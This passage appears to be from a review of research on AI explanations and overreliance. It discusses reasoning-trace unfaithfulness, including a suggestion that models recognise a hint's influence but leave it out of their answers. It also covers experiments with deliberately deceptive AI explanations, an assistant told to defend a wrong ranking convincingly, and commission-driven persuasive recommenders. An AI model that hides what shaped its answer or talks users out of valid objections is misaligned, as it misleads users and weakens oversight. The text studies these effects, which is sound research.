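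Sellers have some reason not to disappoint customers. Tintarev and Masthoff earlier found that people considered overestimates less helpful than underestimates, especially for expensive purchases. Qin and colleagues argue that misleading explanations damage trust over time. But this restrains sellers only if customers notice. Among people who used the openly persuasive assistant without labels, 22.3% reported any bias.

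Customers are even less likely to notice that they missed something better. If an assistant makes a quiet hotel sound dull, the traveller doesn't stay there and so never discovers the mistake. The sponsored hotel may be as pleasant as the traveller expected. Measuring disappointment would therefore miss this tactic, the one most closely linked to the sponsors' success.

A better test would have people rate the recommended item and a few rejected ones from the assistant's descriptions, then try them all. If the explanations serve the user, they should raise expectations for the items the person turns out to like and lower them for the others, regardless of who pays the commission. Salvi and colleagues favour stronger measures than labels, such as separating the part of the system that makes recommendations from commercial goals and having outsiders inspect its instructions.

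## Written explanations and reasoning traces from chat assistants

An assistant can write a persuasive explanation even when it isn't selling anything. A traveller who asks why it recommended the Corvina will get a fluent paragraph about the quiet street and the short walk, whether or not those factors influenced the recommendation. Many assistants also let users see some of the reasoning before the answer, which looks like better evidence of why the assistant gave that answer.

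### What users see

Besides the answer, an assistant may show:

- **A written explanation:** prose reasons that come with the answer, or that follow when the user asks for them.
- **A reasoning trace:** the text the model produced before its answer, including false starts and repeated checks.
- **A summary of the trace:** a shorter and tidier version, which a second model may write.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the raw reasoning trace. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download, shows the full trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to the company's own downloadable models, advises developers not to show users the raw trace, because it may contain harmful content or the developer's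 private instructions. It recommends a summary, as in ChatGPT, where a second model blocks harmful content. Another reason to hide traces is that they can be long and confusing, according to *what is reasoning*, a software developer's blog post.

Text that appears while a model is working may be ordinary output rather than part of the reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, models such as GPT-5.5 can write visible text between stretches of hidden reasoning. A message such as "Now I'm comparing walking times" may be an example.

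OpenAI's technical reference, quoted in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, describes summaries as useful for "understanding the model's reasoning process". But a summary is further from that process than the trace is. It doesn't affect the answer, and it may leave out the part of the reasoning that mattered to the answer, even if the trace is faithful.

### Whether a trace shows what produced the answer

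A trace has the form of a path-based explanation, but it may not be faithful. Researchers often test this by asking a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, a faithful trace should mention the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 downloadable reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

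The rate was only 53.9% for hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. Such hints are common in everyday conversation. If the traveller mentions that a colleague loved the Corvina, the assistant may recommend it for that reason but produce a trace about distance and noise.

Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. Alternatively, answers may omit the hint simply because they are shorter. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

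Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no readable text could include everything a model computes. They mainly tested three small, now old models. The hint test classed at least 80% of the models' traces as unfaithful, but other tests often gave a different result. For example, when they replaced some of these traces with three dots, the answer changed in up to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the hint. The traces had therefore influenced those answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

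Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. If *c* of *n* traces mention it, the chance is

> 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance for one model, Gemma, came close to 90% with 16 traces. It stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra traces made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an answer.

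The objection is reasonable about what models can report, but a user normally sees only one trace. If 2 of 10 traces mention the hint, the chance that at least one of five picked at random from those ten mentions it is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, but the chance for a single trace is 20%. If the missing hint is the main reason to doubt the answer, an incomplete trace can mislead the user as badly as an unfaithful one.

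### Explanations compared with the passages behind them

An unfaithful explanation could still help users if it exposed wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5, a now very old model that powered ChatGPT at the time. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false, which other people had written to be as misleading as possible.

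GPT-3.5 read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and wrote a short explanation of whether it was true. Its verdict was wrong 22% of the time. The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16, and the table gives the share of claims that each group judged correctly:

| What participants saw | When GPT-3.5's verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
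| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, and they took 1.0 minutes per claim with explanations instead of 2.5. But they accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts that came with an explanation, while people who saw only the claim made the same mistakes 51% of the time. People who saw both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, and adding the passages didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

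The last row shows dual explanations, which Si and colleagues call contrastive. GPT-3.5 wrote one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, and participants saw no overall verdict. Participants were much more accurate than with ordinary explanations when the ordinary explanation would have been wrong, but less accurate when it would have been right. GPT-3.5 was right far more often than wrong, so overall accuracy with dual explanations would be roughly 69%, lower than with ordinary explanations. Dual explanations were also no better than the passages.

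No group saw GPT-3.5's verdicts without explanations. People might have accepted the verdicts alone just as readily, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the verdicts.

### What reasons add to a wrong verdict

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared AI verdicts with and without explanations. In their experiment, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. One group saw only "true" or "false", and the other also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

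GPT-3, an even older model than GPT-3.5, wrote the reasons. The researchers gave it a headline followed by "This is true because" or "This is false because", and it completed the sentence. This let them get a reason for either verdict on the same headline.

| | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of adding a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

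Wrong verdicts with reasons made people's beliefs less accurate than wrong verdicts alone did. They also changed people's ratings more than right verdicts with reasons did. Both effects were statistically significant. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. Right verdicts may also have agreed more often with what people already thought, leaving less to change.

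The researchers selected the best of several explanations for each headline, so an average GPT-3 explanation would probably have been less convincing. A current model may write more convincing ones without any selection.

An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. The part on trivia is less reliable. In one example, the researchers treat the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and classify the explanation that it is orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

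### When users can't check the answer

Palod and colleagues compared written explanations with reasoning traces and summaries of those traces. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not easily solve the problem themselves, so they gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges.

DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model in early 2025 but now old, answered the problems. Each person saw eight of its answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the rest varied.

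There were five conditions, with 25 people in each:

- **Answer only:** the problem and R1's answer.
- **Trace:** R1's full reasoning trace as well as its answer.
- **Summary:** a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.
- **After-the-fact explanation:** an argument by DeepSeek V3, another model, that R1's answer was correct.
- **Dual explanation:** arguments by DeepSeek V3 for and against R1's answer.

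| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, after-the-fact explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points but left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Summaries and dual explanations both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Measured by the difference between the two acceptance rates, people distinguished right from wrong answers about equally well with traces and with dual explanations. The researchers conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations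 persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only dual explanations help people tell the difference, but their figures support only part of this.

The researchers also write that traces and after-the-fact explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their own figures, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with traces, 43.9% with after-the-fact explanations and 40.9% with dual explanations.

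Most of the differences between conditions could be due to chance. In the main statistical model, dual explanations led to significantly more accurate judgements than the answer alone (p = .032) and significantly less overreliance than after-the-fact explanations (p = .017). But in a simpler comparison, the difference in accuracy between dual explanations and the answer alone could be anywhere from −2.6 to +17.0 percentage points.

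Dual explanations do seem to have the advantage of improving people's judgements without making them accept more answers overall. People accepted 57.3% of answers both with dual explanations and with the answer alone, compared with 64.5% with traces. This caution is useful when half the answers are wrong, but less so when the AI is more accurate. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, their judgements would be correct 72% of the time with traces and 66% with dual explanations, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

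The arguments against an answer weren't always informative. In the paper's example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. DeepSeek V3's argument against the answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong, but identified none in the solution. Doubts like these apply to right and wrong answers alike, which may be why people rejected more right answers with dual explanations than with traces.

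The benefit also depended on whether people thought they could solve the problem themselves. When they said they couldn't, their judgements were correct 58.9% of the time with traces, 56.7% with dual explanations and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they thought they could solve it with more time, accuracy was highest with dual explanations, at 64.0%. These groups were small, so the order may not hold in a larger study.

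### Why fluent text is a weak signal

Participants found the after-the-fact explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the traces. They did so even though DeepSeek V3 had written the after-the-fact explanations from only the problem and the answer, without access to R1's reasoning.

People's impressions of a trace were also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. But the published rates imply that the answer was wrong in about 45% of the cases where they found the trace helpful and 56% of the cases where they didn't. The difference in accuracy was much too small to justify the difference in acceptance.

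A convincing explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if the model is less likely to produce one for a wrong answer. Suppose a hypothetical assistant is right 80% of the time, and writes a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In 100 answers, 72 will be right with a convincing explanation and 16 will be wrong with one. A convincing explanation therefore raises the chance that an answer is right only from 80% to 82% (72/88). If the assistant could write convincing explanations for only 10% of its wrong answers, a convincing explanation would raise the chance to 97%.

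Models can often argue both for and against the same claim. One false claim in Si and colleagues' study included the statement that baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that Torre ranked fifth when asked to refute the claim, but wrote that he ranked third when asked to support it. The model cited Wikipedia in both arguments, and some participants believed the wrong one.

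An unconvincing explanation can be more informative than a convincing one. In the invented example, 8 right answers and 4 wrong ones have unconvincing explanations, so such an answer has a 67% chance of being right, compared with 80% for answers overall.

### How often contradictions give a mistake away

Fluent text can still help users if it contains a visible contradiction. In one case from Si and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. A participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim and correctly judged the claim true.

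When the explanation was wrong, participants who saw only the explanation still judged correctly 35% of the time. In those cases, 40.7% of their comments mentioned a contradiction like the one above. If the comments are representative, contradictions helped these participants catch about 14% of GPT-3.5's mistakes. When participants who also had the passages judged correctly despite a wrong explanation, 63.5% of their comments mentioned the passages and 15.9% mentioned a contradiction.

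Explanations for wrong answers often contain no contradiction. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, only 3 of the 12 had one. Both studies used older models, so their rates may not apply to current assistants.

A reason can also fail to support a verdict without contradicting it. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically invalid if it wouldn't establish the verdict even if it were true. Such explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines (by 0.35 points, p = .02), but not clearly less effective at making people doubt true ones. The researchers balanced the numbers of valid and invalid explanations, so the study doesn't measure how often models produce invalid ones.

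Readers can easily mistake hesitation in a trace for a contradiction. R1's trace for the integral says "But wait" more than once, although its answer was correct. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display traces, some participants became more doubtful after seeing repeated checks and hesitations. Most of the others linked their trust to how well they understood the trace. People judged answers correctly 17 times out of 18 with the raw trace, 16 with a timeline and 17 with a diagram of the trace's parts. The questions were easy, so the study can't show whether a clearer display helps people find mistakes.

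Dual explanations offer another clue when a model can't argue for one side. Si and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes supported the same answer in both arguments, even when told to argue for opposite ones. Participants cited this agreement in 26.9% of their comments on dual explanations. A more capable model may be able to argue plausibly for either side more often, which would remove this clue.

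## Explanations that users can question in a conversation

In a conversation, a traveller who isn't satisfied with an explanation can ask about whatever they want explained. They might ask "Would you still recommend the Corvina if I didn't mind noise?", "Why not the Brenner?" or "How do you know the street is quiet?" Each question needs a different answer, and developers can't know in advance which one a traveller will ask.

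Letting users ask questions can also reveal misunderstandings that developers would not have expected. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, collected 60 conversations in which people asked about explanations of image classifiers, programs that identify what a photo shows. Several people who had seen heatmaps took the name literally and thought the program measured the temperature of the animals in the photos. Others thought the explanation method was the classifier.

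Only 16 of the 397 questions were about how to read the pictures. Far more were about basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is or what an explanation method is for. One person noticed that the classifier and the explanation method were separate and asked how anyone could be sure they followed the same logic. This is the problem of faithfulness, and it can't be resolved with a heatmap alone.

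### Conversations that improved understanding

In a study of 120 university students and staff, Zhang and colleagues tested whether these conversations helped. Half of the participants exchanged text messages with a human expert they thought was an AI system. The other half spent 15 minutes reading the same kind of explanation alone.

Everyone took the same test before and after. They saw five photos and the answers of three classifiers, which were right on 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% of images in a standard collection. All three gave the same answer for each photo, so people had to use the explanations to work out which classifier would be most accurate on new images. Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

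The explanations came from LIME or from Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from a network's internal calculations. The table gives average scores before and after the session:

| | Chose the best classifier | Felt understanding (1–7) | Trust in the explanation method (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
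| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

Conversation improved both people's test results and how well they felt they understood the explanations, while reading did little for either. But how well people felt they understood didn't match their test results well. After a conversation, they felt they understood LIME almost as well as Grad-CAM, yet they still chose the wrong classifier 47% of the time with LIME and only 8% with Grad-CAM.

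The researchers selected photos for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation. This was reasonable for testing whether people could use a good explanation, but real explanations are often less helpful. The researchers also didn't test whether people accepted wrong answers, or whether their increased trust was justified.

### A loan experiment that measured reliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested reliance on AI recommendations. Its 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 details such as income and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. The AI was a standard prediction model, and the researchers chose the applicants so that it was wrong on three of the ten. In a pilot study, people without AI help were right about 60% of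 the time.

One group saw only the recommendation. The others could also use five explanation tools, which answered different questions:

| Question | What the tool showed |
|---|---|
| Which details mattered most for this applicant? | SHAP weights |
| What would have changed the recommendation? | The smallest change to the application that would reverse it |
| What if the applicant earned more? | The AI's recommendation for an edited application |
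| How does income affect decisions in general? | A chart of the AI's predictions at different incomes |
| Which steps led here? | A path through a decision tree |

The dashboard group opened the tools from a row of tabs. A second group used them through a scripted conversation, choosing questions from buttons and menus. A third group had a similar conversation that also referred to the three details that participants had said mattered most to their own decisions. The fourth group could type any question to an assistant running on GPT-4, now an old model. The assistant chose a tool and put its results into words.

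He and colleagues published how often people agreed with the AI and how often they were right, but not the share of wrong recommendations they accepted. That share can be worked out, because there were only two possible decisions and the AI was wrong on 30% of the cases. If people accept a share *r* of right recommendations and *w* of wrong ones, then

> agreement = 0.7r + 0.3w
>
> accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

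Subtracting the second line from the first gives *w* = 0.5 + (agreement − accuracy) / 0.6. For the group without explanations, agreement was 74% and accuracy 62%, so *w* is 0.5 + 0.12/0.6, or 70%. The two acceptance columns below come from this calculation and are approximate because the published averages are rounded.

| | Accuracy | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted (overreliance) | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Average time |
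|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 76% | 70% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 29% | 34 min |
| Scripted conversation | 67% | 90% | 87% | 23% | 52 min |
| Scripted, with the user's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 85% | 26% | 45 min |
| Language model | 63% | 87% | 93% | 11% | 62 min |

Explanations made people more willing to accept recommendations, especially wrong ones. Every group with explanations was significantly less likely than the recommendation-only group to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and every group would have done better by accepting all the recommendations, which were right 70% of the time.

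The language-model group did worst at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong, significantly worse than the dashboard group. He and colleagues report no significant difference between the language model and the scripted conversations, so it's less clear that free conversation was worse than choosing questions from a menu. They also added the language-model group later, outside their preregistered plan, so its members may have differed from the others. The AI made only three mistakes, so each person had at most three chances to keep a right answer.

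People overrelied on the AI even though they looked at the explanations. The language-model group spent the longest on the study, and the researchers required everyone with a conversational interface to view at least two kinds of explanation for each applicant. This effort seems to have made them defer to the AI more.

### Felt and tested understanding

He and colleagues found no significant difference in questionnaire scores for understanding between the dashboard and the scripted conversations. People with any of these three interfaces rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but ratings weren't significantly higher for the conversations than for the dashboard. In their abstract, He and colleagues write that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but their statistical tests don't support this.

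For a more objective measure, the researchers compared the three details each person considered most important with the AI's SHAP ranking. The language-model group's choices matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. However, people had named the details that influenced their *own* decision, so someone who knew exactly what the AI had used but disagreed with it would get a low score.

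He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, where people think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they are asked to explain it. Similarly, a few clear answers about income and credit history might make people feel they understand the loan AI, and make them less likely to question it.

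The study didn't test this directly. Researchers could do so by asking people to rate their understanding of how the AI decides, explain how it decides, and then rate their understanding again. A lower second rating would probably mean that they had overestimated their understanding at first.

He and colleagues found that people who felt they understood the AI better also agreed with it more and kept their own correct answers less often. That fits the illusion, but a general tendency to trust automated systems could also explain it, since people with that tendency both felt they understood the AI better and agreed with it more. A simpler explanation is that all five tools showed how the AI reached its recommendation or might change it, and none showed whether the applicant would repay the loan.

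### When the replies themselves are wrong

A language model can also misreport what an explanation tool found. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, by Feustel, Rach and colleagues, tested this in 2025 with 20 questions that users had asked about loan and diabetes predictions. It compared the original system's scripted replies with new ones by an OpenAI model (the paper names both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old). Nine AI experts and 11 other people rated the replies in random order, on a scale from 1 to 5.

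Both groups found the language model's replies more coherent, plausible and useful than the scripted replies. But the experts rated them less accurate, at 3.8 compared with 4.5. The gap was widest for SHAP, at 2.4 compared with 4.6, because the model sometimes misread which direction on the chart favoured the applicant. Accuracy ratings from the other participants did not differ significantly, and these participants preferred the language model's replies even for SHAP.

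The study was small and the experts often disagreed about accuracy, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, it suggests one way the GPT-4 assistant could have harmed people's understanding in the loan experiment. The people who used that assistant also used a different mix of tools, so the wording of the replies wasn't the only difference. They opened the chart of general effects 3.6 times on average, compared with about 14 times in the scripted conversations.

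### Why the two experiments disagree

Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could use good explanations to choose between classifiers, while He and colleagues measured whether people could reject individual wrong recommendations. Conversation can help people choose a classifier without helping them reject a wrong recommendation. Once someone understands that a heatmap shows which areas of an image affected the classifier's output, they can prefer a classifier that relied on the cat over one that relied on the background. But someone who understands that the loan AI gave most weight to credit history still doesn't know whether this applicant will repay.

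The people or programs answering the questions also differed. Zhang and colleagues used human experts, who could notice that someone thought the heatmap showed temperature and correct them. The scripted assistant could only offer its five tools, and the GPT-4 assistant could give fluent but wrong answers. No experiment has used human experts in the loan task, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the quality of the answers.

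### Users who doubt an answer and then accept it

People can ask good questions and still end up with the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found this when they looked for patterns in the clicks, scrolling and typing of their 77 participants, whose assistant gave answers with planted errors. They divided the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a machine learning program to group similar stretches, and checked which groups came from people with high or low overreliance. Besides the difference in copying and pasting, they found four patterns:

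- People with low overreliance often began by reading the task carefully. This never appeared in the groups of recordings linked to high overreliance.
- When ranking survival items, people with high overreliance switched between the assistant and the task three or four times in ten seconds, apparently looking up each item. People with low overreliance read the assistant's answer and then ranked the items themselves.
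- People with high overreliance scrolled quickly to a large area of the page, while people with low overreliance placed the cursor precisely and changed individual words.
- Some people with high overreliance paused, wrote and rewrote a follow-up question, and eventually accepted the assistant's answer.

Only nine people showed the last pattern, all of them working on the ranking task. They had noticed real problems, and one pointed out in a question that the moon has no air. But the researchers had told the assistant to keep to its wrong ranking and justify it convincingly. One participant explained their disagreement and reported that "it convinced me".

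The participant who was persuaded had debated the assistant's conclusion. Another participant, who had low overreliance, used the assistant as a source of facts, asking what conditions on the moon were like and how each item could be used, and then ranked the items alone. This is only one case, but it suggests that follow-up questions help more when the answers give users something to reason with.

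These patterns don't show what caused the overreliance. The 15-minute limit may have made some people hurry, and the questions that didn't help people here might have helped if the assistant had admitted its mistakes when challenged.

### Follow-up questions when other sources are available

Outside the laboratory, people can leave the conversation and check an answer elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions with four options each. A chatbot using GPT-4.1, an older model, showed an answer to each question with links to sources, and three of the six answers were wrong. People could ask the chatbot questions, press a button to search the web, or use any other site or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

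Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open websites or other AI tools, but more likely to send the chatbot a message. People who are more willing to question an assistant may therefore be less inclined to check its answers elsewhere.

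When the chatbot was wrong, people who sent it more messages, visited more websites or consulted other AI tools weren't significantly more likely to find the right answer. The researchers had chosen the wrong answers from common misleading search results, which made the right ones harder to find by searching. The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited.

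People who were more familiar with AI and chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, while those who felt more familiar with the topic of the question were less accurate.

The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants saw plain answers, and the other half saw the same information with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with it (p = .030), after accounting for factors such as trust and familiarity. But the warm version didn't significantly reduce accuracy, which is possible because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

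Warmth seems to have increased agreement in general. Its estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, though the result for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). A friendly tone doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct, so any extra agreement it produces is likely to include agreement with wrong answers.

Access to other sources wasn't enough on its own to eliminate overreliance. The study can't show how much this access reduced overreliance, because all the participants had it.

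### What people ask in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people question an assistant when nobody is studying them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for this in records of about 98,000 conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The newest were from October 2025. An AI model classified what users wrote after each answer:

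- **Accepting:** the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer.
- **Checking:** the user asked for a source, a reason or confirmation.
- **Challenging:** the user said that the answer was wrong or offered a correction.

Users checked or challenged the assistant in 28.7% of the 368,644 cases where they replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. This percentage excludes answers that received no reply, so it leaves out people who accepted an answer and closed the window, as well as those who gave up on the assistant. Users had chosen to share some of the conversations publicly, and those conversations may be unusual.

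Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. This pattern partly resembles the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where some people always checked and others never did, but differences between conversations accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the real conversations.

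The assistants often gave users little to check. About 32% of their answers mentioned research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a visible web address. The true gap may be smaller, because the records didn't preserve every link and the program that detected mentions of authority made mistakes. After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high as after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. These small differences don't show that the uncertain wording caused users to check or challenge the answers.

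The labels are also imperfect. A human reviewer agreed with the model's label for 89% of the replies it labelled as checking and 92% of those it labelled as challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

Records like these cover people's own questions over many turns, and no researcher sets the error rate or requires anyone to read an explanation. But they don't show whether the assistant was right, so researchers can't use them to calculate an overreliance rate. They also don't show whether someone opened a source or checked an answer elsewhere, so a user who carefully confirmed a fact and one who never thought about it would both count as accepting it.

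After users challenged the assistant, they accepted its new answer in their next reply 39.9% of the time. The assistant had presumably corrected a mistake in some of these cases, but in others it may have talked the user out of a valid objection, as it did with the participant in the survival task. Liu and colleagues could tell the difference because they had planted the wrong answer.

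## Does explaining reduce overreliance? The argument premise by premise

The participant who pointed out that the moon has no air had found a real fault in the assistant's answer. People can notice a fault and still accept the answer, so spotting it is only one of the things that have to go right before an explanation prevents a mistake. Suppose the assistant recommends the Hotel Corvina as quiet and quotes the guest who heard nothing in February, but builders started work next door in March. The explanation will save the traveller from a noisy week in June only if all of these hold:

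1. **Users attend to the explanation.** The traveller reads the quotation.
2. **It looks different when the output is wrong.** It contains some sign of trouble, in this case the date of the review.
3. **Checking it costs less than doing the task.** Looking into the review takes less effort than researching hotels in Vienna.
4. **Users know enough to see the fault.** The traveller realizes that a review from February says little about noise in June.
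5. **Users then reject the output.** The traveller books another hotel.

If each of the five steps succeeds in 80% of the cases that reach it (an invented figure), the explanation prevents 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the mistakes that users would otherwise have accepted. Making one step work every time raises this only to 41%. The argument also leaves out correct outputs, which users may reject because the explanation looks odd.

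### Users attend to the explanation

Spillner and colleagues found that many users barely look at explanations. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that people take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and seldom judge its content. Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people stop and think. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

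In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. On a quarter of the meals, a simulated AI failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient. Its feature-based explanations showed how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

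Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the published averages, so it is approximate.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
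|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but barely changed overall accuracy. People also seem to have accepted fewer correct suggestions, which were three times as common as incorrect ones, but Buçinca and colleagues didn't test whether that drop was statistically significant. When they counted the whole decision, including the replacement people chose, overreliance was 30% with immediate explanations and 26% with the forcing designs, and the difference was not significant.

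People also found the forcing designs more complex. Trust and liking fell significantly only among people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. Their overreliance also fell most, from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance.

Enjoying hard thinking doesn't always reduce overreliance, though. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of its individual predictions reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among those with a high one.

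The meal experiment shows that forcing designs can improve on explanations that people see immediately. It doesn't show that the explanations helped, because everyone with AI support saw them. People may have overrelied less simply because they had formed their own answer first. A group that had to wait or decide first, and then saw only the AI's suggestion, would have tested this. Even with the forcing designs, people did much worse than people without AI in cases where the AI was wrong.

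The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so showing help only on request may work about as well as a delay. But the button in this experiment hid the AI's suggestion as well as the explanation, so people had to look at the question before they saw an answer. A chat assistant that gives its answer and puts only the explanation behind a "Why?" button loses this benefit.

Users who already believe the answer also have little reason to click. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source. Explanations on request probably help people who already have doubts more than people who overrely. One advantage is that users who don't ask for a persuasive explanation won't be persuaded by it.

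### The explanation looks different when the output is wrong

Fok and Weld compare two AI answers, both explained with highlighted text. In the first, the AI's answer is that Einstein was born in Ulm, and it highlights a sentence in a trusted source that confirms this, which settles the question. In the second, the AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the text that influenced it. The reviewer praises the special effects and the theme but ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but they can't show that it gave too little weight to the ending.

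The two explanations have the same format, so the type of explanation doesn't determine whether a mistake will be visible. Fok and Weld think visible mistakes are rare in most tasks, because an AI often gives a credible reason for a bad decision. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a user who sees that reason may reject the answer. Even a more careful user has to do the task from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

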